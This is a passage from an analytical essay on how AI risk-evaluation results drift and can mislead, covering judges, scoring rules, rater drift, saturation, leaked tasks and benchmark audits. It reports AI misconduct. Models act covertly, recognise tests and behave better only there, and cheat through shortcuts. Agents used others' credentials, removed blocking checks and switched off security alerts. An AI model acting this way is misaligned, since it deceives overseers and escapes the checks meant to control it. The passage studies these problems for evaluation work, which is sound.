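Agreement statistics can also miss a shift in grades, which is the error that matters most for a series. If an old judge gives four answers the grades 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a new judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the judges rank the answers identically and their grades correlate perfectly, even though changing the judge has raised every grade by one point. The version of the intraclass correlation that Krzemińska and colleagues use would also be perfect in its standard form, which ignores constant differences between raters. A laboratory needs to check the average difference between the judges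 and whether that difference varies between weak and strong answers.

The laboratory can compare the old and new judges by having both grade the same stored transcripts. It must do this before the provider withdraws the old judge. The call-centre figures can't replace this check, because they come from older judge models and don't concern risk.

### The rule for combining scores

ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much a scoring rule can matter. ARC Prize reports that people can solve every environment, which gives a human baseline of 100 per cent. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. The figures are compatible because the first counts what people can solve, whereas the second is an average that also accounts for how many actions they needed. An AI score of 60 per cent would be well below the first figure and above the second.

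*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a spreadsheet workbook in which assessors rate many ways a system could cause harm. The workbook takes the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, so that many minor risks do not obscure a serious one.

The maximum and the average can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, four scenarios have risk levels of 3, 3, 4 and 7 in the first year, and all four have a level of 6 in the second. The maximum falls from 7 to 6, while the average rises from 4.25 to 6. A series can use either rule, but it has to use the same one throughout.

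The maximum also tends to rise when assessors consider more scenarios, even if the system has not changed. Wisakanto and colleagues offer shallow and deep versions of their procedure, and the deeper ones add scenarios about interactions between risks. The workbook reports those levels in separate columns, and a code on each assessment records which procedure the assessors used. Readers can at least see when two maximums come from searches of different depth.

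### Fixed conditions or the strongest elicitation

Laboratories can keep all these parts the same for every model or adapt them to bring out each model's best performance. The second approach is called elicitation. Fixed conditions make models easier to compare, but estimating the worst that could happen requires strong elicitation.

ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare models from different developers under one interface. A scaffold built for a particular task can contain much of the solution. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a hand-crafted scaffold and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. The high score reflects the work of the engineers who built the scaffold more than the model's ability to learn new games. Fixed conditions also make it harder for an evaluator to keep adjusting the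 test until the result looks right.

However, the same test conditions do not favour every model equally. OpenAI argues that tests should let its models retain their reasoning, because it trains them to do so and sells them in products that work this way. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, partly accepts this in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He excludes scaffolds built for the benchmark but allows general-purpose settings available to all of a provider's customers. He acknowledges that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

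The argument for strong elicitation is stronger in a risk assessment, because a determined attacker will not stick to a minimal interface. Any developer can use the features in Astra's second test, and TNW reports that the chip company Nvidia built a scaffold with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3, up from 30.2 per cent. If these games measured a dangerous ability, anyone basing a safety decision only on the Standard scores would have badly underestimated what users could do.

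But a laboratory can't show that it has found the strongest elicitation, because a better scaffold might still raise the score. Elicitation techniques also improve over time, so a series of best-effort scores mixes progress in models with progress in elicitation. Sol's score, for example, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent without any change to the model itself. A developer that wants a low risk score also has an incentive to stop trying early.

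Cost is another constraint. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the first results are unclear or indicate a higher risk. Its example is HonestCyberEval, a cyber test that shows models the sections of code that contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help probably poses little risk of finding flaws unaided. Success is only weak evidence of danger, so an evaluator would then turn to a more realistic and more expensive test.

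Reserving the expensive test for stronger models saves money but can leave a gap in the series. The old model may have a result only on the cheap test, while the new model's most important result may be on the expensive one. To compare them, the evaluator should run the cheap test on the new model even when everyone expects it to pass. If the new model gets everything right, the cheap test can confirm that it has improved but not by how much, so the evaluator also has to run the old model on the expensive test.

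Reporting both kinds of score is most useful, because scores under fixed conditions show how models compare, while scores under the strongest elicitation better estimate what a capable user could achieve. ARC Prize has decided to publish both from now on, each labelled. For Astra at maximum effort, the two runs together cost about $43,000, which a small evaluator could not afford for every model.

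Readers can also confuse the two scores, as happened with 99.9 and 7.8 per cent even though ARC Prize had labelled its results. A table showing the earlier and new models' scores on both scaffolds would help. For Sol and Astra that table is incomplete, because OpenAI reported Sol's improved score only for the public games and ARC Prize reported Astra's for the unpublished semi-private set.

### Severity and likelihood bands

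Many risks can't be tested directly, so assessors have to judge how bad an event would be and how likely it is. They can interpret words such as "severe" and "unlikely" very differently. The workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues replaces these words with bands, adapting a method from nuclear power and spaceflight.

Severity has six bands, from marginal harm to a global catastrophe. The workbook defines each band on several dimensions, including deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. Likelihood has nine bands. The highest covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10 within the period of the assessment, and the lowest covers anything less likely than 1 in a trillion. Assessors compare their scenario with reference examples for each scale, choose a band for severity and one for likelihood, and record their reasons. A fixed table then converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

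The bands make it harder for a rater's standards to shift unnoticed, because a number of deaths has a more stable meaning than the word "severe". They also avoid false precision about events that have never happened. But the scale is coarse. The seven likelihood bands between the highest and the lowest cover eleven powers of ten, so some of them must span more than a factor of ten, and a risk in one of those could become ten times as likely without changing bands.

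Near a boundary, on the other hand, a small change of judgement is enough to move the result. The workbook asks assessors to break a scenario into steps. In a simple case:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If an assessor puts each of the three probabilities at 0.5, their product is 0.125, or odds of 1:7, which is in the highest band. If the assessor is slightly less worried the following year and puts each at 0.4, the product is 0.064, or odds of about 1:15, which is below that band. Three small shifts in the same direction then look like a lower risk. A reviewer can use the written reasons for each step to find out whether new evidence or a change of mood caused the shift.

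A team will also tend to produce higher levels than a single assessor, because the workbook uses the highest of the team's final estimates to avoid underestimating the risk. Team members first make independent estimates, then discuss large disagreements and may revise their figures, but they do not have to agree. The code on each assessment records the procedure's version and whether one person or a team did the work. When Wisakanto and colleagues described the workbook, it was an early version in its first user tests, and they report no trial of whether different teams, or the same team a year later, reach the same levels.

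### When raters' standards drift

*A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* (Flanagan, Das and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways in which expert ratings can change at a bank. New guidelines may change what experts mean by "factual". Experts may apply the same scoring guide unevenly over time, or give generous scores, knowingly or not, to speed up a model's approval. When experienced raters leave, their successors may not know the reasons behind a metric. Flanagan and colleagues rate these problems as medium or high in probability, based on the judgement of the bank's own experts rather than on measurement.

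They recommend dated versions of the guidelines, blinded reviews, rotation of reviewers and regular checks of how well raters agree. Agreement checks can miss drift, because raters who have all come to expect more of models may agree perfectly while giving lower grades than before. Discussion within a team has the same weakness, since it brings raters closer to each other but not to last year's standard.

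Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes to deal with differences in how people use a scale. These are short descriptions of fixed cases, which people rate alongside what the researchers are studying. Because the descriptions stay the same, a change in the ratings of these cases suggests that the raters have changed.

As a hypothetical example, an evaluator could write three vignettes about a model's help to an attacker. In the mild one, the model repeats facts from a textbook. In the middle one, it corrects mistakes in the attacker's plan. In the severe one, it writes a working attack and adapts it when the first attempt fails. Raters grade a mix of these vignettes and answers from the newest model on a scale from 1 to 5.

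| Item | Grade last year | Grade this year |
|---|---|---|
| Mild vignette | 1 | 1 |
| Middle vignette | 3 | 2 |
| Severe vignette | 5 | 4 |
| Newest model at the time | 3 | 3 |

Last year's model was level with the middle vignette and this year's is above it, so risk has risen, even though the models' grades suggest no change. The rise was hidden because the raters now give the middle vignette a lower grade. This drift is uneven. The mild vignette still gets a 1, so adding one point to all of this year's grades would be wrong.

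The evaluator can avoid choosing a correction by reporting only where each model falls among the vignettes. Counting ties, three vignettes give seven positions, from below the mild one to above the severe one. Last year's model is in position 4 and this year's is in position 5. This is less detailed than a calculated correction, but it does not require the distance between a 2 and a 3 to stay the same.

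Raters consult the workbook's reference examples when choosing a band, so they know which band each one belongs to. But they have to grade a vignette without knowing its earlier grade, because otherwise it can't reveal drift. An evaluator could turn some reference examples into vignettes by removing their labels and keeping them out of the guide. Last year's transcripts can reveal drift in how raters grade answers, but vignettes also work for scenarios that no model has yet produced.

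The method assumes that raters apply the same standard to vignettes and to real cases. Raters who recognise a vignette from last year may not, so the evaluator should hide the vignettes among similar items and use several at each level. The method also assumes that the descriptions keep their meaning. "Finds a known flaw in a company's software" may describe a serious threat one year and a minor one the next, once companies have learned to repair such flaws within hours. Raters would then give lower grades even though their standards had not changed. If raters start to rank the vignettes differently, their idea of what counts as harmful has probably changed, and the evaluator should not use the vignettes to correct the series.

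## How an unchanged test can stop measuring the same risk

A laboratory could hold every part of its instrument fixed, from the wording of the exercises to the raters' standards, and still publish a misleading trend. The argument has three steps:

1. A risk metric is useful only while its link to the construct holds, so that a higher score means more of the ability or behaviour in question.
2. Changes in AI systems or in the world can break that link even when nobody has touched the test.
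3. A fixed test can therefore show a change in risk that has not happened, or miss one that has.

The first step follows from the definition of a risk metric as an indirect sign of risk, and the third follows from the first two. The second is a factual claim, so the argument depends on the evidence for it.

The earlier equation, Y = f(θ) + e, can't represent this kind of failure, because it makes the average score depend only on the true level of the construct. A fuller version is

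Y = f(θ, η) + e

η stands for everything else about the system that affects its score, such as whether its training data included the exercises, whether it recognises a test, and how it formats its answers. Even if the instrument f is unchanged, the score can change because η has changed. The score can also stay the same while θ rises, because it is already at the top of the scale.

### Saturation

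ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games, went from nearly impossible for AI models to nearly solved in 16 months. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The best models scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). By September 2026, the top score was 95.0 per cent.

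The test also hid differences between models that scored near the bottom of its scale. Chollet and colleagues generally treat scores below 5 per cent as noise. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, tied at 3.0 per cent, although they had scored 34.5 and 53.0 per cent on the easier ARC-AGI-1.

The loss of information is easiest to see in log-odds, which allow for the bunching of scores near 100. If a system solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of that share is √(p(1−p)/n). A small change in the share changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

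standard error of the log-odds = 1/√(np(1−p))

The table applies this to a test of 100 tasks. The last column shows how much the score rises when a model's log-odds increase by 1.

| Score (%) | Standard error (points) | Standard error (log-odds) | Rise in score for the same gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.59 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 23.1 |
| 95 | 2.2 | 0.46 | 3.1 |
| 98 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 1.3 |

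Error bars in percentage points are misleading near the top of the scale, where they shrink and make a score of 98 per cent look more precise than a score of 50. The same improvement in log-odds that takes one model from 50 to 73 per cent takes another from 98 to just over 99. On a 100-task test, that is about one more task, so progress seems to have stopped on a chart. To measure a model at 98 per cent as precisely in log-odds as one at 50 per cent, a laboratory would need almost 1,300 tasks of the same difficulty instead of 100.

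These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard and independent. In practice, the few unsolved tasks may be the hardest, or they may be faulty. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes faulty questions in MMLU, a quiz covering many academic subjects. The best score rose from 43.9 per cent in 2020 to 90.2 per cent in 2025, but about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so an honest test-taker can't score much above 93. Researchers have also found flawed tasks in the coding test SWE-bench Verified. The highest achievable score on a test can therefore be several points below 100, and a model may reach it while still seeming to have room for improvement.

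In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) propose a saturation index. They calculate a ratio, R, by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap. The index is exp(−R²), so it approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, which they class as high or very high saturation. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are just as hard to tell apart but remain far below the ceiling.

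The index depends heavily on one assumption. To keep very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test of n tasks had only √n. If the best model scores 98 on a 100-task test and the fifth-best scores 94, the index is 0.81 (high saturation) with their assumption but 0.12 (low saturation) with the full 100 tasks. In their sensitivity check, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same band when the full number of tasks was used, although the ranking of the benchmarks changed little. The index is therefore better for comparing tests than for deciding when to retire one. The paper also lists ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had resisted saturation, a verdict that quickly went out of date.

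A laboratory with its own series of assessments can use a simpler check, which is to work out before each one the smallest improvement the test could still detect. If the last model solved 98 of 100 exercises, the next could gain only two even if it solved all 100, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### Leaked and practised tasks

A saturated test understates progress, but a test can also overstate it if the answers leak. Benchmark answers end up on public web pages, where a model can learn them in training or find them during the test.

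Anthropic dealt with the second problem in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports the model's test results. The test was BrowseComp, which asks for information that is hard to find on the web. For a set-up with several cooperating agents, an improved detection method flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still solved 8 of them, and the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. For a single agent, Anthropic marked three more flagged answers as wrong without rerunning the problems. The rerun suggests that this overcorrects, because a model that finds a leaked answer might have solved the problem anyway.

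Developers can also train on tasks that closely resemble the hidden ones. In the method described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model generates new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. Once the model has trained on millions of such puzzles, the hidden tasks are no longer unfamiliar to it, even though nobody has leaked them. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a test where Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

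That is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material. It doesn't show how much practice raised the score, and the foundation publishes some puzzles for training. The rise from 3.0 to 95.0 per cent may therefore reflect both better reasoning and familiarity with ARC, in unknown proportions.

Keeping tasks secret gives limited protection. The organisers of the ARC-AGI-1 contests used the same 100 hidden tasks from 2020 to 2024 and gave entrants an estimated 10,000 scores on them. Chollet and colleagues warn that entrants could use these scores to tune their systems to those tasks. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 they studied were private, so they could have missed a real benefit.

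The most direct check is to write fresh tasks to the same specification, then give both the original and fresh tasks to an old and a new model. In this invented example, neither model could have seen the fresh tasks in training.

| | Old exercises | Fresh exercises | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| New model | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| Rise | 20 | 7 | |

The gap widens from 2 to 15 points, so familiarity probably explains much of the 20-point rise. A gap for one model alone could mean only that the fresh exercises are harder. Testing people on both sets helps rule out a difference in difficulty. Chollet and colleagues did this for ARC-AGI-2, matching average human accuracy across the public and hidden test sets to within one percentage point.

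### Models that recognise a test

Some assessments measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. A model that recognises such a test may behave differently from how it would in real use.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research with OpenAI, examined covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Reasoning about being tested made OpenAI's o3 take fewer covert actions. Such explicit reasoning also became much more common during a separate training run that aimed only to improve capabilities. The measured rate of covert actions could therefore fall even if a developer did nothing to make its model more honest.

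The same project trained models not to act covertly. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that this training cut covert actions about thirtyfold on the project's tests, but cut deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent on conversations representative of real use. OpenAI cautions that the two results come from different methods and are not directly comparable, but says one possible reason for the difference is that the models recognised the tests.

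Later measurements show test recognition increasing. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort records of tests from records of real use. They report the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to near the level of American ones within months.

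Measurements of recognition depend on how they are made. Li and colleagues found that using one set of questions for every model can understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. That is larger than the improvement in OpenAI's models across three releases, which was 0.05 (from 0.78 to 0.83). The results also depend on which models produced the records of real use.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on behaviour as mixed. It reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that a model's saying it was being tested had little causal effect on the behaviour of open reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that detection and behaviour are "only weakly coupled"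 in open models, though it examined the effect on behaviour in depth in only one.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models heed warnings. All six did so less often in the test than in comparable real use of OpenAI's coding tool, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, but the result is enough to rule out a standard correction that assumes models always behave better in tests.

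Developers' own reports don't yet include the missing figure. In its audits, Anthropic counts the cases in which a model's recognition of a test appeared to shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the share at 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 43 per cent for the later Mythos 5.2. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Anthropic had described the effects as modest for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

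An easy check is to run the same test with and without a statement that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong post (peralice, 2026), did this with a task that tempts models to cheat by taking a shortcut.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Fall in cheating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 57% | 34% | 23 |
| With a line saying that the task belongs to a benchmark | 53% | 7% | 46 |

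One added sentence doubled the apparent improvement between the two models. The author stresses that the work took only a couple of days and is tentative, and these figures come from a single environment. The check can also fail if a model already recognises the original task as a test. The extra sentence may then change nothing, and the model's behaviour will look consistent even if it acts differently in real use. Comparing test results with records of real use avoids this problem, but only for situations that occur in real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) point out in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

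### Changed output habits

A model can also lose points because it presents its answers differently. This was the subject of a dispute when Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked each version whether particular numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, because the June version ignored the instruction and gave only its verdict.

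Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour and not in its capability, although many readers had taken it as proof that the model had become less capable. They were responding to an earlier version of the study, in which every number was prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite". On a test made up only of primes, that change in guessing appeared as a drop in accuracy.

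The figures of 84.0 and 51.1 come from a revised study with 500 primes and 500 composites, which removed that flaw. The June model called almost 99 per cent of the numbers composite, so it scored about the same as if it had always answered "composite". The March model did well on both primes and composites. The apparent contradiction with the reply may come from the choice of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in their range, more than half of which are even. The March model could have recognised many of the easy ones and still guessed "prime" for the hard ones.

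The revised study therefore shows a real drop in performance under that prompt, but not that the June model had lost the ability to do better under a different one. The scoring of computer code had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it ran without edits, and the June model had begun to add text around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this scoring penalized the model for trying to be more helpful.

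Such an error could be dangerous in a risk assessment. If a new model wraps working attack code in explanations that the scorer can't process, its measured cyber ability falls even though its real ability hasn't fallen. A laboratory can detect this by comparing the length and format of answers across models, reading a sample of new failures, and rescoring the stored answers with a program that accepts more formats. If a model has stopped following an instruction in the prompt, the laboratory also needs to try other prompts, because rescoring can't recover reasoning that the model never wrote down.

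### When the threat changes

A test score can also stop reflecting risk because of changes outside the model. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), an account of OpenAI's methods, explains that fixed safety tests start from known problems in selected environments. As developers give models access to more tools and accounts, new problems appear. Infobae reports that OpenAI used AI agents to search for failures and found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task or removed checks that blocked them. In another case, a user asked an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted the request as covering them. An unchanged test of written answers, designed when models could only produce text, would miss all of these failures.

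Lee sees a similar problem in ability tests, which mostly use self-contained tasks with clear answers. Long projects in real workplaces involve other people and shifting goals. As models take on longer work, the abilities that evaluators can measure may diverge from the ones that matter.

A laboratory can check its coverage by counting how many recent incidents involved methods that its exercises include. Suppose the exercises cover the methods behind 40 of 50 reported intrusions in one year and 20 of 50 in the next. Coverage has fallen from 80 to 40 per cent, even if every model's score is the same. If the threat instead shrinks, for example because companies repair known flaws faster, an unchanged score overstates the risk. The coverage check works only for harms that have already happened and been reported. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the laboratory has to rely on experts' analysis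 of how it could happen.

### An outdated test as a check against regression

Defenders of fixed tests can argue that an outdated test is still useful. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI runs fixed tests to compare generations of models, verify repairs, and detect when old faults return or something that used to work breaks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that replacing each saturated test with a harder one whose scores are incompatible makes it impossible to draw a long-term trend.

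The reply is right about large falls. If one model solves 98 of 100 exercises and its successor solves 80, the difference is more than four times its standard error. Such a drop is visible even on a saturated test, and running the test takes little extra work because the laboratory already has it. A score can also reveal a useful warning sign when it is a misleading measure of capability. The 2023 study detected a change that could break products built on GPT-4, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, although it didn't establish that the model had become less capable.

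How useful a saturated test is depends on which direction of change is dangerous. A saturated test of whether a model refuses harmful requests can still detect a dangerous fall from a high score, but a saturated test of cyberattack ability can't detect a dangerous further rise. METR's suite of software tasks has a similar limit, since its estimates become unreliable above about 16 hours of human work.

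The other mechanisms also weaken regression checks. A model may pass because it remembers the answers after losing the underlying skill, or because it recognises the old test and behaves well only there. A pass then shows that a known fault did not reappear under familiar conditions, but can't show that the fault is gone in real use or that no new danger has appeared. If the laboratory keeps its 100 hacking exercises as a regression check, it should stop presenting their scores as its measure of cyber risk, because readers could take a steady score of 98 as evidence that the risk has levelled off.

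## Corrections, revisions and replacements: which changes are justified

A laboratory has good reason to change its exercises if it finds faults in them or learns that the answers have leaked. How it should treat its old results depends on the kind of change it makes.

| Kind of change | What it does | Example from the hacking test | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Removes an error, so that the instrument works as its makers intended | Repairing a script that rejected right answers | Restatement: recomputing and republishing past results |
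| Revision | Measures the same construct better | Adding harder exercises of the same type | Linking, which expresses results from one instrument on the scale of another, or a parallel run, which applies both methods to the same systems for a time |
| Replacement | Measures a different construct | Testing whole intrusions instead of single pieces of attack code | A new series |

Corrections, revisions and replacements have different requirements because each has different implications for the old results. A correction fixes a result that was wrong even by the laboratory's own standard, and leaving that result in the series would create a jump caused by the error. A revision changes the instrument, but the old result was right for the old instrument, so overwriting it would destroy good information. A replacement redefines the metric, so the old result can't be converted and stays in its own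 series.

How much work it takes to restate results depends on where the error was. If it was in the final calculation, the laboratory can recompute every result from stored scores, as METR did when it corrected an analysis error in March 2026. If the error was in the scorer, the laboratory can regrade stored answers. But if the text of an exercise was wrong, the models answered the wrong question, and the laboratory has to run them again. If an old model is no longer available, the laboratory can drop the faulty exercises and compare all models on the rest.

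### Maintenance and upgrade in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers make a related distinction between maintaining a risk model and upgrading it. The distinction appears in the standard for probabilistic risk assessments published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS). Plant operators use these assessments to estimate how often a serious accident would happen, by combining the failure rates of equipment and people. In maintenance, engineers update the model to match the plant, for example by entering new failure data for a pump, but keep the method. An upgrade introduces a new method, such as a different way of estimating human error, or a significant change in scope. Only an upgrade triggers a peer review of the changed parts.

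The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires holders of a combined licence, which covers building and operating a plant, to "maintain and upgrade" their risk assessments. *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, the NRC's guide to judging the quality of these assessments, cites this rule.

Peer review works only if reviewers have criteria to apply. In 2020, the NRC's *RG 1.200, Revision 3 Briefing for the ACRS Full Committee* noted that the 2009 edition of the standard neither defined newly developed methods nor set requirements for them. NRC staff said this had made their review of some fire-protection applications inefficient, and they planned to fill the gap using industry guidance. The revised guide, announced that December, endorses the 2009 standard with clarifications and exceptions (Federal Register, 2020). ASME (2024) has since issued a new edition of the standard to replace one from 2022.

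For AI, maintenance would include running the same 100 exercises on a new model or adding a newly connected tool to a system's description. A new scaffold, judge or statistical model would be an upgrade, and someone outside the team should review it before anyone bases a decision on the results.

However, the nuclear rule is a poor guide to how much a change will move the results. If a laboratory replaces ten leaked exercises with ten fresh ones of the same type, it has kept its method, but the score could move by up to ten points. AI evaluators therefore need to measure the instrument effect even for routine changes. They can use the distinction between maintenance and upgrade to decide which changes need outside review. Reviewers would also need agreed criteria for AI test methods, or they would face the same gap the NRC found.

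### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It promised new scores once people had checked the flagged problems. Epoch released version 2 on 12 June and gives the number of changes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

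| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

Epoch corrected or removed 147 of FrontierMath's 350 problems, or 42 per cent. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Epoch restated some past results by adding version 2 scores for "a selection of notable models", according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts.

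Each model needs its own restated score because the change from version 1 to version 2 can raise some scores much more than others. Suppose that all problems are equally hard and that a faulty problem never gives credit for a right answer. A model that solves a share p of the sound problems would then score 0.58p on version 1 and p on version 2. A weak model's score would rise only from about 6 to 10 per cent, but a strong model's would rise from about 52 to 90 per cent. No model could score above 58 per cent on version 1.

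Version 2 scores can be compared with each other but should not be compared with version 1 scores. Version 1 remains available for anyone who needs the old series. An old model with only version 1 results can still be compared with a new model on the 203 problems that Epoch left unchanged, if the old model's answers to the individual problems are available.

Most of these changes were corrections, but removing problems may also have changed what the test measures. Epoch removed 14 per cent of the problems in Tier 4 and less than 2 per cent of those in the lower tiers. If the removed problems were unusually hard, Tier 4 has become easier as well as more accurate. Restating the scores removes the resulting jump from the series, but in that case a score of 90 per cent would represent slightly less ability than it would have if all 50 problems had been repaired and kept.

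### Two coding tests that OpenAI dropped

SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix real faults in open-source software, using hidden tests to check their work. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers filter 1,699 problems from an earlier one down to 500. By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown.

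OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to additional bugs that it left out. The faulty tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If correct solutions fail on all of them, the highest score a model can earn without inside knowledge is 83.6 per cent, less than 3 points above the best score at the time.

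OpenAI also found that the tasks had leaked into training data. It used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could recall some of the original repairs or task descriptions in detail. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Better tests would not have fixed the leak, because the models had already seen the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

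SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are both supposed to measure the ability to do software engineering unaided, although Pro uses longer and more realistic tasks, so the switch to Pro was a revision in purpose. But OpenAI announced it without restating earlier scores or linking the two scales, so in practice scores from before and after the switch can't be compared. Large differences between early models on Verified are still informative, since OpenAI says the benchmark gave a strong signal at first, but the last six-point rise is not very informative.

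The new benchmark did not last long either. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of all tasks), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

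These faults moved scores in both directions, because overly strict tests reject good solutions and tests that check too little accept incomplete ones. Even if the best model solved every sound task, 8 to 14 of its 80.3 points must have come from tasks that reviewers considered broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models passed by copying solutions from the projects' histories.

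An independent check supports OpenAI's finding. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, a user who audited the whole set judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figure is higher, at 30 per cent, but it includes tasks whose main fault was a test that checked too little, which made them too easy to pass. Without those tasks, the figures from OpenAI's reviewers fall to between 23 and 25 per cent, close to the top of the independent range.

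### Correcting only the tasks that strong models fail

OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject good solutions, but it rarely finds tests that accept bad ones, because models usually pass those tests.

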